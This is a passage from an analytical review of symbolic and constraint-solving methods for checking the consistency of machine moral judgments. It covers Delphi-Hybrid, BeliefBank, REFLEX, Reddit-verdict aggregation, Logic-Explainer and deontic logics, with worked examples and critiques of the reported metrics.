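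This is weighted MaxSAT written as arithmetic. In Li and Manyà's general method, a constraint counts as satisfied only if at least one of its alternatives is true. The constraint "do not keep both i and j" has two alternatives, dropping i and dropping j, with values 1 − xᵢ and 1 − xⱼ. The method therefore requires (1 − xᵢ) + (1 − xⱼ) ≥ xᵢⱼ, which rearranges to the inequality above.

The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the event and its paraphrases, and 1 for its verdicts on parts of the event and for the rules. Jiang and colleagues chose these numbers because they worked well on development data, which are examples reserved for tuning. Resolving a conflict always adds 1.

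Dropping a node therefore lowers the score by its weight and raises it by one point for each kept node it conflicts with. In the best solution, a weight-3 node can still conflict with up to three other kept nodes, and a weight-1 node with one.

### A constructed example

This invented example shows how the formula behaves. Delphi judges an event and its one paraphrase "neutral", so there are two neutral nodes of weight 3. Parts and rules supply n negative nodes of weight 1. Each neutral node conflicts with every negative node, for 2n conflicts in total.

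Keeping only the neutral nodes scores 6 + 2n, with 6 for the nodes and 2n for the resolved conflicts. Keeping only the negative nodes scores n + 2n. Keeping all the nodes scores 6 + n, because it resolves no conflicts.

| Negative nodes (n) | Keep only neutral | Keep only negative | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 + 10 = **16** | 5 + 10 = 15 | 11 |
| 6 | 6 + 12 = **18** | 6 + 12 = **18** | 12 |
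| 7 | 6 + 14 = 20 | 7 + 14 = **21** | 13 |

With five negative nodes the answer is neutral, and with seven it is negative. Choosing all of one side resolves every conflict, whichever side it is, so the conflicts add the same amount to both scores and only the node weights matter, 6 for neutral and n for negative. Selections that mix the two sides score lower. In a graph like this, the solver gives the same result as a weighted vote.

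Each additional neutral paraphrase that passes the filter adds 3 to the neutral side, so three more rules have to disagree before the answer changes. This extra weight is reasonable if Delphi's errors on different wordings are unrelated. If Delphi misjudges the act itself, it will probably repeat the mistake on every paraphrase, and the extra weight will make the mistake harder for the rules to correct.

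The formula does not guarantee consistency. Suppose the event is judged neutral, its paraphrase is judged negative, and these two weight-3 nodes conflict only with each other. The score is 6 for keeping both nodes and 3 + 1 = 4 for keeping one, so the solver keeps both, although they are opposite verdicts on what should be the same act. If there are no other nodes, the majority vote is a tie.

Ties can also arise inside the solver. Suppose no paraphrase passes the filter, and a neutral event node conflicts with two negative rule nodes. Keeping all three nodes scores 5, as does keeping only the event (3 + 2) or the event and one rule (3 + 1 + 1). If each remaining node has one vote, the first choice gives a negative answer, the second a neutral one and the third a tie. Because the scores are equal, the system's answer depends on how the software breaks ties.

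If each resolved conflict added 4 to the score instead of 1, the solver would never keep both nodes of a conflicting pair. No node has a weight above 3, so dropping one of the two would always raise the score. However, the solver would make more arbitrary choices. In the example with an event and a paraphrase, keeping either node alone would score 3 + 4 = 7, so the solver would have to pick one of two equally good solutions. The stricter rule would also remove one judgment from pairs that are only in tension, such as the bear and the child.

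### Gert's principles as word counts

The rules in Delphi-Hybrid come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people implicitly use. Stratton-Lake (2005) lists the ten rules in a review of Gert's book *Common Morality*. Five forbid inflicting basic harms directly: killing people, hurting them, disabling them, and taking away their freedom or their pleasure. The other five forbid deceiving, cheating, breaking promises, breaking the law and neglecting one's duty, which cause those harms indirectly. None of the rules is absolute. To decide whether breaking one is justified, Gert has people first establish the morally relevant facts by answering ten questions. They then estimate what would happen if everyone knew that such violations were allowed, and if everyone knew they were not. The violation is justified if the first outcome would be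 better.

Gert (2011), in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, gives examples of relevant facts, including the relationship between the two people, whether the person acts intentionally or only knowingly, and whether the situation is an emergency. He also separates rules, which everyone must follow unless there is a justification for breaking them, from ideals, which encourage but do not require people to prevent or relieve harm.

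Delphi-Hybrid keeps the topics of Gert's rules but little of this procedure. Comparing the counts for protecting and killing is a crude substitute for asking whether a killing is justified. The counts can reflect hints of an emergency or a motive, but they leave out Gert's question about what would happen if everyone knew such acts were allowed. A count of protective words could also favour a burglar if COMET inferred that he carries a gun "to protect himself".

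Jiang and colleagues chose the words for the word lists by looking at development examples, so the lists may miss harms that people describe in unfamiliar terms. Because COMET is itself a neural network, it can also make wrong inferences, which can lead a sound rule to a wrong verdict.

The number of nodes per principle is another moral choice, although it looks technical. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues explain in *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, the page that accompanies their code, that one principle may produce several nodes depending on engineering details. For instance, the program may apply "do not kill" once to the whole event and once to a part. Each node has a weight of 1, so a principle with two nodes counts twice as much as a principle with one. In the constructed example, two extra nodes for a rule would change the answer from neutral to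 negative.

The choice of Gert's theory is also open to challenge. Jiang and colleagues reply that they do not endorse it and used it only to show that such rules can be added, since no theory lists every moral rule and other sets could replace Gert's. This is a fair defence of a demonstration, but the choice is still not neutral, because different rule sets lead to different verdicts.

Stratton-Lake compares Gert with W. D. Ross, a philosopher who also tried to systematize common-sense morality. For Ross, helping others is a moral requirement, while for Gert it is usually an ideal. A rule set based on Ross could therefore return "negative" for walking past a lost child, while the same act might not violate a set containing only Gert's ten rules. Stratton-Lake finds intuitions that support each view and concludes that neither has a clear advantage on this point. A solver cannot choose between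 the two rule sets, since each can be consistent.

Gert would also reject the assumption that every query has one right answer. He argues that fully informed, impartial and rational people can still disagree about questions such as abortion, partly because they rank harms differently. Delphi-Hybrid can accommodate this disagreement because users who do not need a single verdict can take the graph itself as the output. On a disputed question, the graph would show the considerations supporting each side, which a single majority verdict would hide.

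### Accuracy on hard and ordinary queries

To test the system, Jiang and colleagues took queries that the public had typed into an online demonstration of Delphi and selected morally charged ones that were difficult for Delphi. Five people judged the event described in each query, and the majority verdict became the reference answer. The researchers separated events on which all five agreed from those on which they did not, because a mismatch with the majority verdict means less when people disagree. They also tested the system on a sample from the Norm Bank, the source of Delphi's training data.

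| Test set | Change in accuracy from Delphi to Delphi-Hybrid |
|---|---|
| Difficult queries from the public | +3.7% |
| Norm Bank sample | −2.0% |

The loss is more than half as large as the gain, though Jiang and colleagues call the loss minimal and the gain relatively sizeable. If both figures are percentage points, the hybrid improves overall accuracy only when more than about 35% of queries resemble the difficult ones. It might therefore be more useful where users try to trick the system than where they ask about everyday manners. *Humanistic, Pluralistic, and Coevolutionary AI Safety and Alignment* (Jiang, 2025), a summary of the lead author's research, reports the 3.7% gain but not the loss.

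The choice of test sets affects both numbers. The difficult queries were ones that gave Delphi trouble, so a different system of equal overall quality would tend to do better on them just by making different mistakes. The Norm Bank sample favors Delphi, because Delphi trained on the same kind of data. A random sample of the public's queries would give a fairer comparison.

Accuracy here is also two-way, with the positive and neutral classes merged. Correcting a judgment from "neutral" to "positive" therefore does not change the score, even if it resolves a conflict in the graph.

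The comparison is between Delphi alone and the complete hybrid, so it does not show how much the solver contributes. The gain could come from the paraphrases, the parts or the rules, combined by a simple vote. The published examples raise this possibility. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's direct verdict is neutral and the final answer is negative. The graph has 11 nodes, of which nine are negative:

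- both paraphrases, one of which is "mass genocide in the name of the greater good";
- the part "mass genocide";
- two versions each of rules for killing, moral valency and moral impartiality.

A majority vote would reach the right answer before the solver removed anything. In the bear example, five of the nine nodes are neutral, so a vote would again give the system's final answer. Measuring the solver's contribution would require comparing the full system with a plain vote and a weighted vote over the same nodes.

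A more certain benefit of the graph is that people can inspect it. A developer who disagrees with an answer can see which verdicts produced it and correct a faulty rule or change its weight. Jiang and colleagues argue that this transparency makes a small loss of accuracy acceptable. But the graph does not explain the individual verdicts. For example, it shows that Delphi labelled a paraphrase negative, but not why.

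The reported results also don't show whether Delphi-Hybrid contradicts itself less often than Delphi. Jiang and colleagues present the solver as a way to improve consistency, but they report accuracy. They could have counted the conflicts among the nodes before and after solving, but that would have measured consistency only within each graph, and a user sees only the final answer.

Delphi-Hybrid builds a separate graph for each query. Suppose a user asks about "hiding a cat from a landlord" and later about "keeping a cat without telling the landlord". The system generates new paraphrases, parts and inferences each time, so one answer may be neutral and the other negative. Similar paraphrases in the two graphs would make agreement more likely but would not ensure it. Answers about a general rule and a particular case can also conflict if the user asks about them separately. To force such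 answers to agree, the program would have to put both queries into one graph and encode the relation between them as a hard constraint.

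## Constraint solving over model beliefs and over many people's judgments

Delphi-Hybrid uses MaxSAT to select among judgments about a single event. Four research systems from 2021 to 2023 use the same technique to correct a language model's answer to one question using its answers to related ones. Their developers tested them only on factual and commonsense questions, not moral ones. In 2026, a team at the University of Toronto applied a MaxSAT solver to Reddit users' judgments of moral disputes, rather than to a model's judgments.

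### Repairing a model's answers

In all four systems, a program collects a model's true/false answers to a group of related statements, along with the model's confidence in each, and then obtains constraints that link the statements. The penalty for changing an answer roughly equals the model's confidence in it, so the program changes a low-confidence answer when it conflicts with several high-confidence ones.

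The systems differ mainly in where the constraints come from. For *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) took 2,612 constraints, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish", from two databases of everyday concepts and checked the implications by hand. They questioned Macaw, a question-answering model, about 85 animals and plants. Macaw accepted nearly every true statement, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For instance, it accepted both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. The solver rejected "vertebrate" because Macaw also accepted that a pine is a tree, and rejecting "plant" would have broken many other constraints.

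BeliefBank measures consistency as the percentage of rules "if A, then B" for which the system accepts B, counting only rules where it accepts A. The solver raised this percentage from 72.5% to 96.0%. It also raised F1, an accuracy score that penalizes both missed truths and accepted falsehoods, from 69.3 to 85.8. However, the accuracy test favours the method because the team labelled some facts about each animal or plant by hand and derived the other reference answers from the same constraints that the solver used.

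Constraints chosen by hand cover only the subjects someone has worked through. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) therefore used an NLI model to generate them. Their system, ConCoRD, turns each question and answer into a statement, predicts the likeliest relation between each pair of statements, and ignores predictions below a confidence threshold. With BeliefBank's facts and a Macaw model of the same size, consistency rose from 83.5% to 92.0% and F1 from 83.1 to 91.4. When the team used BeliefBank's constraints instead, consistency reached 93.4%, but F1 reached only 86.2.

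*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) has GPT-3 write the related statements itself. Given "War cannot have a tie", GPT-3 writes reasons why this is true and reasons why it is false, then does the same for each reason. The program keeps only branches that end in a statement GPT-3 treats consistently, accepting it and rejecting its negation or the reverse. An NLI model then judges which statements entail or contradict each other, and a solver labels them true or false. The method was right on 72.5% of a set of commonsense statements, compared with 58.1% for asking GPT-3 directly.

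REFLEX (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023, *Language Models with Rationality*) also builds its constraints from a model's explanations, but it checks whether the model accepts each rule as well as each statement. Its rules can have several premises, such as "a giraffe is a mammal" and "mammals give live birth". It typically generates more than 350 statements per question. On three sets of questions, REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points and changed accuracy by at most one point.

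| System | Source of constraints | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | databases, checked by hand | 72.5% → 96.0% | F1 69.3 → 85.8 |
| ConCoRD | NLI model | 83.5% → 92.0% | F1 83.1 → 91.4 |
| Maieutic prompting | GPT-3's explanations, linked by an NLI model | not reported on this measure | 58.1% → 72.5% |
| REFLEX | the model's explanations, checked by the same model | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |

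The rows come from different tests and starting points, so they do not rank the systems. They do suggest why accuracy sometimes rises with consistency and sometimes stays flat. BeliefBank's constraints and NLI models both add knowledge from outside the model being corrected, while REFLEX used that model's own rules. A solver cannot detect a conflict with a missing rule, and when Kassner and colleagues examined 50 of REFLEX's wrong answers, about 30% involved one. In one case, the system concluded that a person cannot survive the loss of a lung, because it had not generated the rule that someone with two lungs can live with one.

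### A successor that asks the model to revise

The models in these systems are now several generations old. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, tested newer ones on 390 case files. Each file contains premises, such as the rules for scheduling meetings, and linked questions. The model classifies a statement as entailed by the premises, contradicted by them or neither, and then translates its answer into a logical formula.

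After each answer, a solver checks whether all the formulas and premises can be true together. If they cannot, it identifies a group of conflicting answers, and the model proposes a revision. The program gives priority to revisions that leave earlier answers unchanged. After two failed attempts, it changes the current answer to "unknown".

With DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets free of contradictions rose from 56% to 94%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Salla and colleagues compared this with a majority vote over 20 sampled answers to each question. Voting removes some random errors, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 86%. But it treats each question separately, so only 63% of its question sets were free of contradictions. It also took almost twice as long.

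The case files cover logic puzzles, timetables and access rules, which have definite premises. In ethics, the preference for earlier answers would itself need to be justified. If a model excuses a white lie and later condemns a similar one, the order of the questions is a poor reason to keep the first verdict.

### The discursive dilemma

A group can contradict itself even when none of its members does. Suppose three judges consider whether Ana wronged a customer by telling him a product was in stock. One thinks she told a harmless lie, and another thinks she made an honest mistake.

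| | Ana lied | If Ana lied, she acted wrongly | Ana acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Majority voting can produce logically inconsistent judgments even when each judge's answers are consistent. For example, most judges might hold that Ana lied, and most that lying would make her act wrong, yet most might deny that she acted wrongly. This problem is known as the discursive dilemma. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting procedure can treat all voters equally, accept any consistent set of views from each, decide every proposition by the same rule from the votes on that proposition alone, and always give a complete and consistent result.

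Replacing votes with numerical scores does not avoid the problem. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's third figure is the product of the first two. Multiplying the averages of the first two figures gives a total output of 3,090 billion euros, but the average of the third is about 3,016 billion.

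A solver restores consistency by overruling the majority on at least one question. In Ana's case, it would treat the logical link between the three columns as a hard constraint and look for the consistent row that matches the most of the nine individual answers. The majority row matches six but is inconsistent. The best consistent rows are the three judges' own rows, which match five each. The first judge's row overrules the majority view that Ana did nothing wrong. The second judge's row overrules the majority on the rule about lying, and the third's on whether she lied.

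With equal weights, the three rows tie. If one judge's answers count even slightly more than the others', that judge's entire view becomes the group's view. Dietrich and List call these methods distance-based rules. They choose the consistent set of judgments with the smallest total distance from the individual ones. These rules guarantee a consistent answer, but in a case like this the answer depends on the weights or on how the software breaks ties.

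### Weighing Reddit comments

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) combines many people's moral judgments from r/AmItheAsshole, the forum from which van Nuenen and Sachdeva took their posts. The forum's official verdict on who is at fault comes from the most upvoted comment. Munir and colleagues object that this rewards popularity and early posting, and they try to combine the commenters' reasons instead.

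The 600 selected posts each had at least 50 comments and a sharp split over the narrator's guilt. A post with only the verdicts "narrator at fault" and "narrator not at fault" would qualify only if each verdict made up at least about 32% of the comments.

GPT-5.1 reads each top-level comment and records whether, according to the commenter, the narrator caused harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologized. These four yes/no features are the predicates. The model also marks the quality of the comment from 1 to 5 on five scales, which set the weights:

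- For harm and intent, the weight is (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias.
- For empathy and apology, it is (ethical principle + fairness) × freedom from bias.

A comment's weight can therefore range from 2 to 50, so one comment with the highest weight can outweigh 24 with the lowest. The solver Z3 then chooses yes or no for each predicate to minimize the total weight of the contradicted comments. A fixed table turns the result into a verdict.

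| Harm | Intent | Empathy or apology | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | narrator not at fault |
| yes | yes | either | narrator at fault |
| yes | no | yes | no one at fault |
| yes | no | no | everyone at fault |

The solver does less here than in the systems described earlier. Each constraint concerns one predicate, and there are no hard constraints, so nothing links harm to intent or empathy to apology. The total penalty is the sum of four independent penalties, and the solver minimizes each by picking the answer with more total weight. A weighted majority vote on each predicate would give the same result without a solver. Every combination of answers is allowed, so the four answers cannot contradict one another.

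The discursive dilemma can still arise between the predicates and the verdict. Take three invented comments with equal weights:

| | Harm | Intent | Empathy | Verdict from the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | yes | yes | no | narrator at fault |
| Comment 2 | yes | no | yes | no one at fault |
| Comment 3 | no | yes | no | narrator not at fault |
| **Majority on each predicate** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** | **narrator at fault** |

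The system blames the narrator, although two of the three commenters do not. In the results, the system's most common change was from "not at fault" to "at fault". Munir and colleagues attribute this shift to well-argued comments that noticed what narrators had left out, and to the removal of herd behaviour. Voting on predicates separately could produce some of the same shift even if every comment had the same weight.

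### What the 62% and the 86% measure

The system's verdict differed from Reddit's in 372 of the 600 cases, or 62%. Reddit's verdict here is the label of the highest-scoring comment, which may not be the most common label, although Munir and colleagues call it the majority label. A simple count of the labels might also often differ from the top comment on posts chosen for disagreement. The study doesn't report that count, so the 62% cannot be attributed to the weights or the solver.

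To check the new verdicts, three reviewers assessed 50 high-conflict posts without seeing Reddit's label or the solver's answers on the four predicates. They agreed with the system 86% of the time. If this means 43 posts out of 50, the confidence interval runs from about 74% to 93%. The study does not report how the three reviewers' opinions were combined or how often they agreed with one another, and its limitations section mentions single reviews per post. It also does not report whether the reviewers saw the system's verdict before giving their own, which could have raised agreement, since several verdicts may look reasonable on a disputed case.

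The figure is still informative if the reviewers reached their verdicts independently. Suppose the system also disagreed with Reddit on 62% of these 50 posts, which is 31 posts. The reviewers could then have agreed with Reddit only on the 19 posts where the system did and the seven where they rejected the system's verdict, which is at most 26 posts, or 52%. That would be a clear advantage for the system over the top comment, but it would not show an advantage over a simple vote among commenters. Munir and colleagues call the result a consistency check and do not treat the reviewers as a moral ground truth.

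The first step of the system was less reliable. People who checked GPT-5.1's analyses of 400 comments judged 81% of the analyses correct. In 7% of cases, the model was wrong about what the comment attributed to the narrator.

### Moral commitments in weights and predicates

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that developers cannot avoid moral theory by combining many people's views. Someone still has to decide whose views count, how to elicit and measure them, and which procedure to use to combine them. In their view, these are all moral choices, and aggregation makes them harder to see.

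The Reddit system, for example, counts only the views of people who comment on one English-language forum. It can consider only what its four predicates cover, and Munir and colleagues acknowledge that these omit power, consent, proportionality and the history between the people involved. If a manager pressures an employee into a favour, the power imbalance can affect the verdict only if a commenter's remarks lead GPT-5.1 to record harm or intent.

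Some rules in the verdict table are also morally disputed. One clears the narrator whenever there is no harm, so someone who tries to ruin a friend's wedding and fails is not at fault. Many people would reject that verdict, and it conflicts with any ethical framework that judges intentions. Another rule is that an apology never changes the verdict on intentional harm. These rules may be defensible, but calling the outcome "logically coherent" does not justify them.

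One reply is that every alternative has commitments too. Counting each comment equally assumes that a careless insult deserves as much influence as a careful argument, and following the top comment lets whoever attracts the most votes decide. A second reply is stronger because it addresses the charge of concealment. A network trained on thousands of verdicts has no line that sets how much an apology counts, but people can criticize and change published formulas and tables. A critic of the wedding verdict, for example, can point to the first row of the table and propose a different one.

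This reply covers only part of the system. The formula for the weights is public, but GPT-5.1 assigns the marks that go into it, and the model's standards for bias or ethical principle are not written down in the same way. A comment marked 1 instead of 5 for freedom from bias loses 80% of its influence. If the model tends to treat blunt or unidiomatic English as biased, people who write that way lose influence, and the formula does not show why. Developers could test how much such choices matter by giving all comments equal weight, using a second language model for the marks, and trying other verdict tables. Verdicts that stay the same under all these changes would depend less on hidden commitments. The 2026 study reports no such test.

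### Wrong relations between statements

A solver uses its constraints as evidence, so errors in them can turn correct answers into wrong ones. On BeliefBank's facts, ConCoRD changed 1,000 of the larger Macaw model's answers, and 277 of those changes were for the worse. The proportion was similar for questions about pictures. The best NLI model also varied from task to task, so good results on factual questions do not show which one will work best on moral questions.

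General moral judgments that allow exceptions, like the one about killing a bear, are particularly difficult to handle. An NLI model may label "lying is wrong" and "lying to protect a refugee is fine" as a contradiction, and raising the confidence threshold would not help if the model makes this mistake with high confidence.

Comparing statements in pairs can also miss a real contradiction. In Ana's case, any two of the majority's three answers can be true together, but all three cannot. Rules with several premises, like REFLEX's, can capture such conflicts, though a program then has to find the right premises.

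A solver can wrongly reject a general rule even when every relation is correct. Suppose a model accepts "stealing is always wrong" with confidence 0.9 and judges 40 kinds of theft. It condemns 37 of them and mistakenly excuses three, each with confidence 0.4. If the constraints are firm, correcting the three mistakes overrides 1.2 of total confidence, while rejecting the rule overrides only 0.9. The solver therefore rejects the rule, because the 37 cases that fit it don't count in its favour. Mitchell and colleagues noticed this problem and added a small reward for accepting both a statement and what it entails. With the larger Macaw model, the change raised F1 from 88.6 to 93.1.

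### Errors that outvote a correct judgment

Many weak constraints can outweigh a strong one. In BeliefBank, Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and weak constraints linked each of these answers to being a cat. Together they outweighed both the correct answer and a strong constraint against it, so the solver labeled "a rat is a cat" as true. The same could happen to a correct moral judgment, such as that reporting a colleague's theft is not a betrayal. If the model also answers that the report harms a friend, breaks a confidence and damages the team's trust, the solver could count these overlapping considerations as three separate reasons to reverse the judgment.

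Adding up evidence works well when errors are independent. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time. When judges share errors on hard cases, the majority can even do worse than the best judge. *STRIVE* (2026) found this in language models that judged plausibility. On 30 test items, a majority vote of five weaker set-ups was right 33% of the time, while the best of the five alone was right 47% of the time. All 11 set-ups in the study missed the same five items, so no vote among them could have corrected those errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also examines correlated errors in panels of language models, using natural language inference data.

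The Reddit system has two possible sources of correlated error. Commenters read each other, so a persuasive but mistaken argument gains weight every time someone repeats it well. GPT-5.1 also analyses a post and its comments in a single call, so one misunderstanding of the story could distort its analysis of many comments in the same direction. The solver would treat the result as broad agreement.

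### Cost

A system that compares every statement with every other needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n statements, or twice as many if it checks entailment in both directions. Twenty statements make 190 pairs, and 350 make 61,075. Maieutic prompting limited its trees to 18 generated statements, and going one level deeper did not improve accuracy. REFLEX handled hundreds of statements by keeping only the rules that came from its explanations, about 80 per question, but this makes it more likely to miss rules.

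The solver is usually fast. ConCoRD's took less than 20 milliseconds per question on average, though some groups of questions were hard enough to require a time limit. Most of the computation goes into running language models to produce the statements and the relations between them. Salla and colleagues' method translates each answer once and checks the whole set together instead of comparing pairs. This adds 44% to 58% to the running time, but their question sets average only about five questions. To keep all its moral judgments consistent, a service would have to check each new one against a growing store of old ones, or decide in advance which old ones are relevant.

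## Checking judgments against explicit rules, proofs and past cases

The constraint solvers described so far compare judgments with one another but do not examine the reasons behind them. Other systems make the reasons explicit, so that a program outside the network can check whether a judgment follows from a stated principle, apply a fixed rule, or compare a new case with old ones. All of these systems require translating ordinary sentences into a form the program can process, which a language model usually does.

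### Proving that a judgment follows from a principle

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, built Logic-Explainer. It has GPT-3.5 explain which moral principle an act violates, and then tests the explanation with a solver. For "I crushed the frog", the process runs as follows:

1. A parser picks out the action (crushed), who did it (I) and what it was done to (the frog).
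2. GPT-3.5 names the principle it thinks the act violates, here physical care, and writes supporting facts: crushing is compression, compression is a pushing force, a frog is an animal.
3. GPT-3.5 translates the facts into Prolog, a programming language made up of if-then rules.
4. The solver works backwards from each possible violation, a method called backward chaining. One of the rules supplied in advance is that an act violates physical care if it does physical harm to an animal. The solver therefore looks for facts that make crushing a physical harm and the frog an animal.
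5. If the solver proves the same violation that GPT-3.5 named, the explanation counts as proved. If the proof also uses every fact GPT-3.5 wrote, the process ends.
6. Otherwise the program keeps only the facts that the proof used, asks GPT-3.5 for missing premises and then for a new hypothesis about the violation, and tries again.

None of the facts about the frog states that crushing is physical harm. The solver fills this gap by comparing word vectors and accepting any match above 0.5. "Pushing force" and "physical harm" score 0.823, so it treats the first as a case of the second. Proofs can then succeed despite small differences in vocabulary, but the match is not a logical step. A child who pushes a dog on a swing also applies a pushing force to an animal, so the solver could use the same rule to conclude that the child did something wrong.

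In another example, "I left from the prison without checking out", GPT-3.5 first wrote that prison is an institution of authority and that checking out keeps people safe. The solver could not derive a violation of authority from these facts without a premise that leaving was disobedient. GPT-3.5 then wrote seven premises, including that one, and the solver found a proof. In the next round, only three premises remained.

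Quan and colleagues tested the system on 311 statements from ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgments. Three people had labelled each statement with the principles it violates.

| Method | Proved, easy set | Proved, hard set | Principle identified (F1), easy | Principle identified (F1), hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 22.9% | 10.3% | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Logic-Explainer, no revision | 40.4% | 31.7% | 52.8 | 58.3 |
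| One revision | 53.6% | 41.4% | 54.4 | 59.1 |
| Two revisions | 62.0% | 51.7% | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| Three revisions | 65.1% | 55.2% | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| Humans | – | – | 85.1 | 83.4 |

Three revisions raised the share of proved explanations by about 24 percentage points on both sets, but the score for identifying the right principle rose by only 4.8 points on the easy set and 0.3 on the hard one. GPT-3.5 can name the wrong principle and still have its explanation proved if it writes facts to match, because a proof shows only that those facts support its hypothesis. All 311 statements describe acts that people judged wrong, so the test does not show whether the system would recognize an acceptable act.

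Logic-Explainer also cannot detect contradictions between judgments. Its if-then rules and facts contain no negation, so they would all hold if every statement were true, which means they can never be inconsistent. The fixed list of principles may still make the judgments more uniform, but Quan and colleagues did not measure this.

### Changing the logic

A later system replaces Prolog with logics that can express obligation and negation. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) lets the user choose the logic in which a language model writes its proof. The model translates the premises, an explanation and a conclusion into formulas. Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover, checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises do not contradict each other, and then attempts the proof. If a step fails, the model revises the explanation, up to three times.

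The four logics differ in how much moral structure they have built in:

- First-order logic covers "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if". It has no operator for obligation, so even the step from "you must submit the assignment" to "you may submit it" needs an added premise.
- KD is essentially standard deontic logic, in which whatever is obligatory is automatically permitted.
- DDLE adds conditional obligations, written O(B/A) and read "given A, B is obligatory". It ranks situations from best to worst, which allows it to say what someone should do after breaking a duty.
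- DDL_CJ, based on work by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, also separates what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen as things stand.

The team wrote or adapted 103 test cases, 47 of them about bioethics, and ran them with GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, both now several generations old.

| Logic | Proved, DeepSeek | Proved, GPT-4o | Syntax errors, DeepSeek | Syntax errors, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
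| First-order | 42.7% | 39.8% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| KD | 76.7% | 77.7% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| DDLE | 60.2% | 51.5% | 16.5% | 12.6% |
| DDL_CJ | 61.2% | 74.8% | 19.4% | 5.8% |

(The published table gives DeepSeek's DDLE result as 6019.0, evidently a misprint for 60.19%, or 62 of the 103 cases.)

Switching from first-order logic to KD nearly doubled the number of proofs on the same cases and models, and successful runs took about 60 seconds instead of more than 100. First-order logic did best on common-sense reasoning, while the other three logics did better on obligations, default assumptions and bioethics. A drawback of the more elaborate logics was that DeepSeek wrote malformed formulas in almost a fifth of the DDL_CJ cases.

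One case concerns a patient who refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever. The task is to prove that one ought to give the treatment, from premises including that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good. According to the explanation, the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but it does not count here because the patient is not competent. The proof failed in three of the logics, where "is a reason for" was an unanalysed label with no logical link to "ought". It succeeded in DDL_CJ after GPT-4o added that, when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence.

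That added sentence is very close to the conclusion. GPT-4o wrote it because the proof had failed, and the prover cannot check whether it is morally correct. Farjami and colleagues say they take no position on how the cases should be decided and want to explain a decision "whatever the decision is". If asked to prove that one ought to respect the refusal, a model might supply a different premise and succeed again. Each proof would be sound on its own, but the two judgments would conflict. To prevent this, a program would have to store the premises from each proof and check new ones against them.

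### Chisholm's paradox

Such a check can go wrong if the logic makes compatible judgments contradict each other. In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave an example with four sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* translates them into standard deontic logic, using g for "Jones goes", t for "Jones tells them he is coming" and → for "if … then".

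| Sentence | Translation |
|---|---|
| 1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | O(g) |
| 2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(g → t) |
| 3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬g → O(¬t) |
| 4. He doesn't go. | ¬g |

The four formulas are inconsistent in standard deontic logic, although nothing seems wrong with the sentences. In this logic, anything that follows from obligatory things is also obligatory, so the first two formulas yield O(t), meaning that Jones ought to tell them. The last two yield O(¬t), meaning that he ought not to tell them. The logic rules out such conflicting obligations.

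Translating the conditional sentences differently makes at least one of them redundant, because it then follows from another sentence.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | contradiction |
| g → O(t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | 2 follows from 4 |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | 3 follows from 1 |
| g → O(t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 |

Redundancy can hide a real conflict. In this logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Since Jones does not go, "if he goes, he must tell them" and "if he goes, he must not tell them" are both true. A checker that used the second translation in the table would accept both pieces of advice from the same model. One that used the first translation would report a contradiction in sensible advice.

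Allowing obligations to conflict does not solve the problem. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains, the two opposite obligations would still follow, and in logics of this family one such conflict makes every act obligatory.

The paradox matters for learned ethics models because much moral advice is about what to do after a wrong, such as apologizing for hurting a friend or owning up to a lie. Carmo and Jones's logic handles these cases by distinguishing two kinds of obligation, so that they no longer contradict each other. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who has decided to break a promise ideally ought to keep it and not apologize, but as things stand ought to apologize. The encyclopedia objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation is supposed to guide action.

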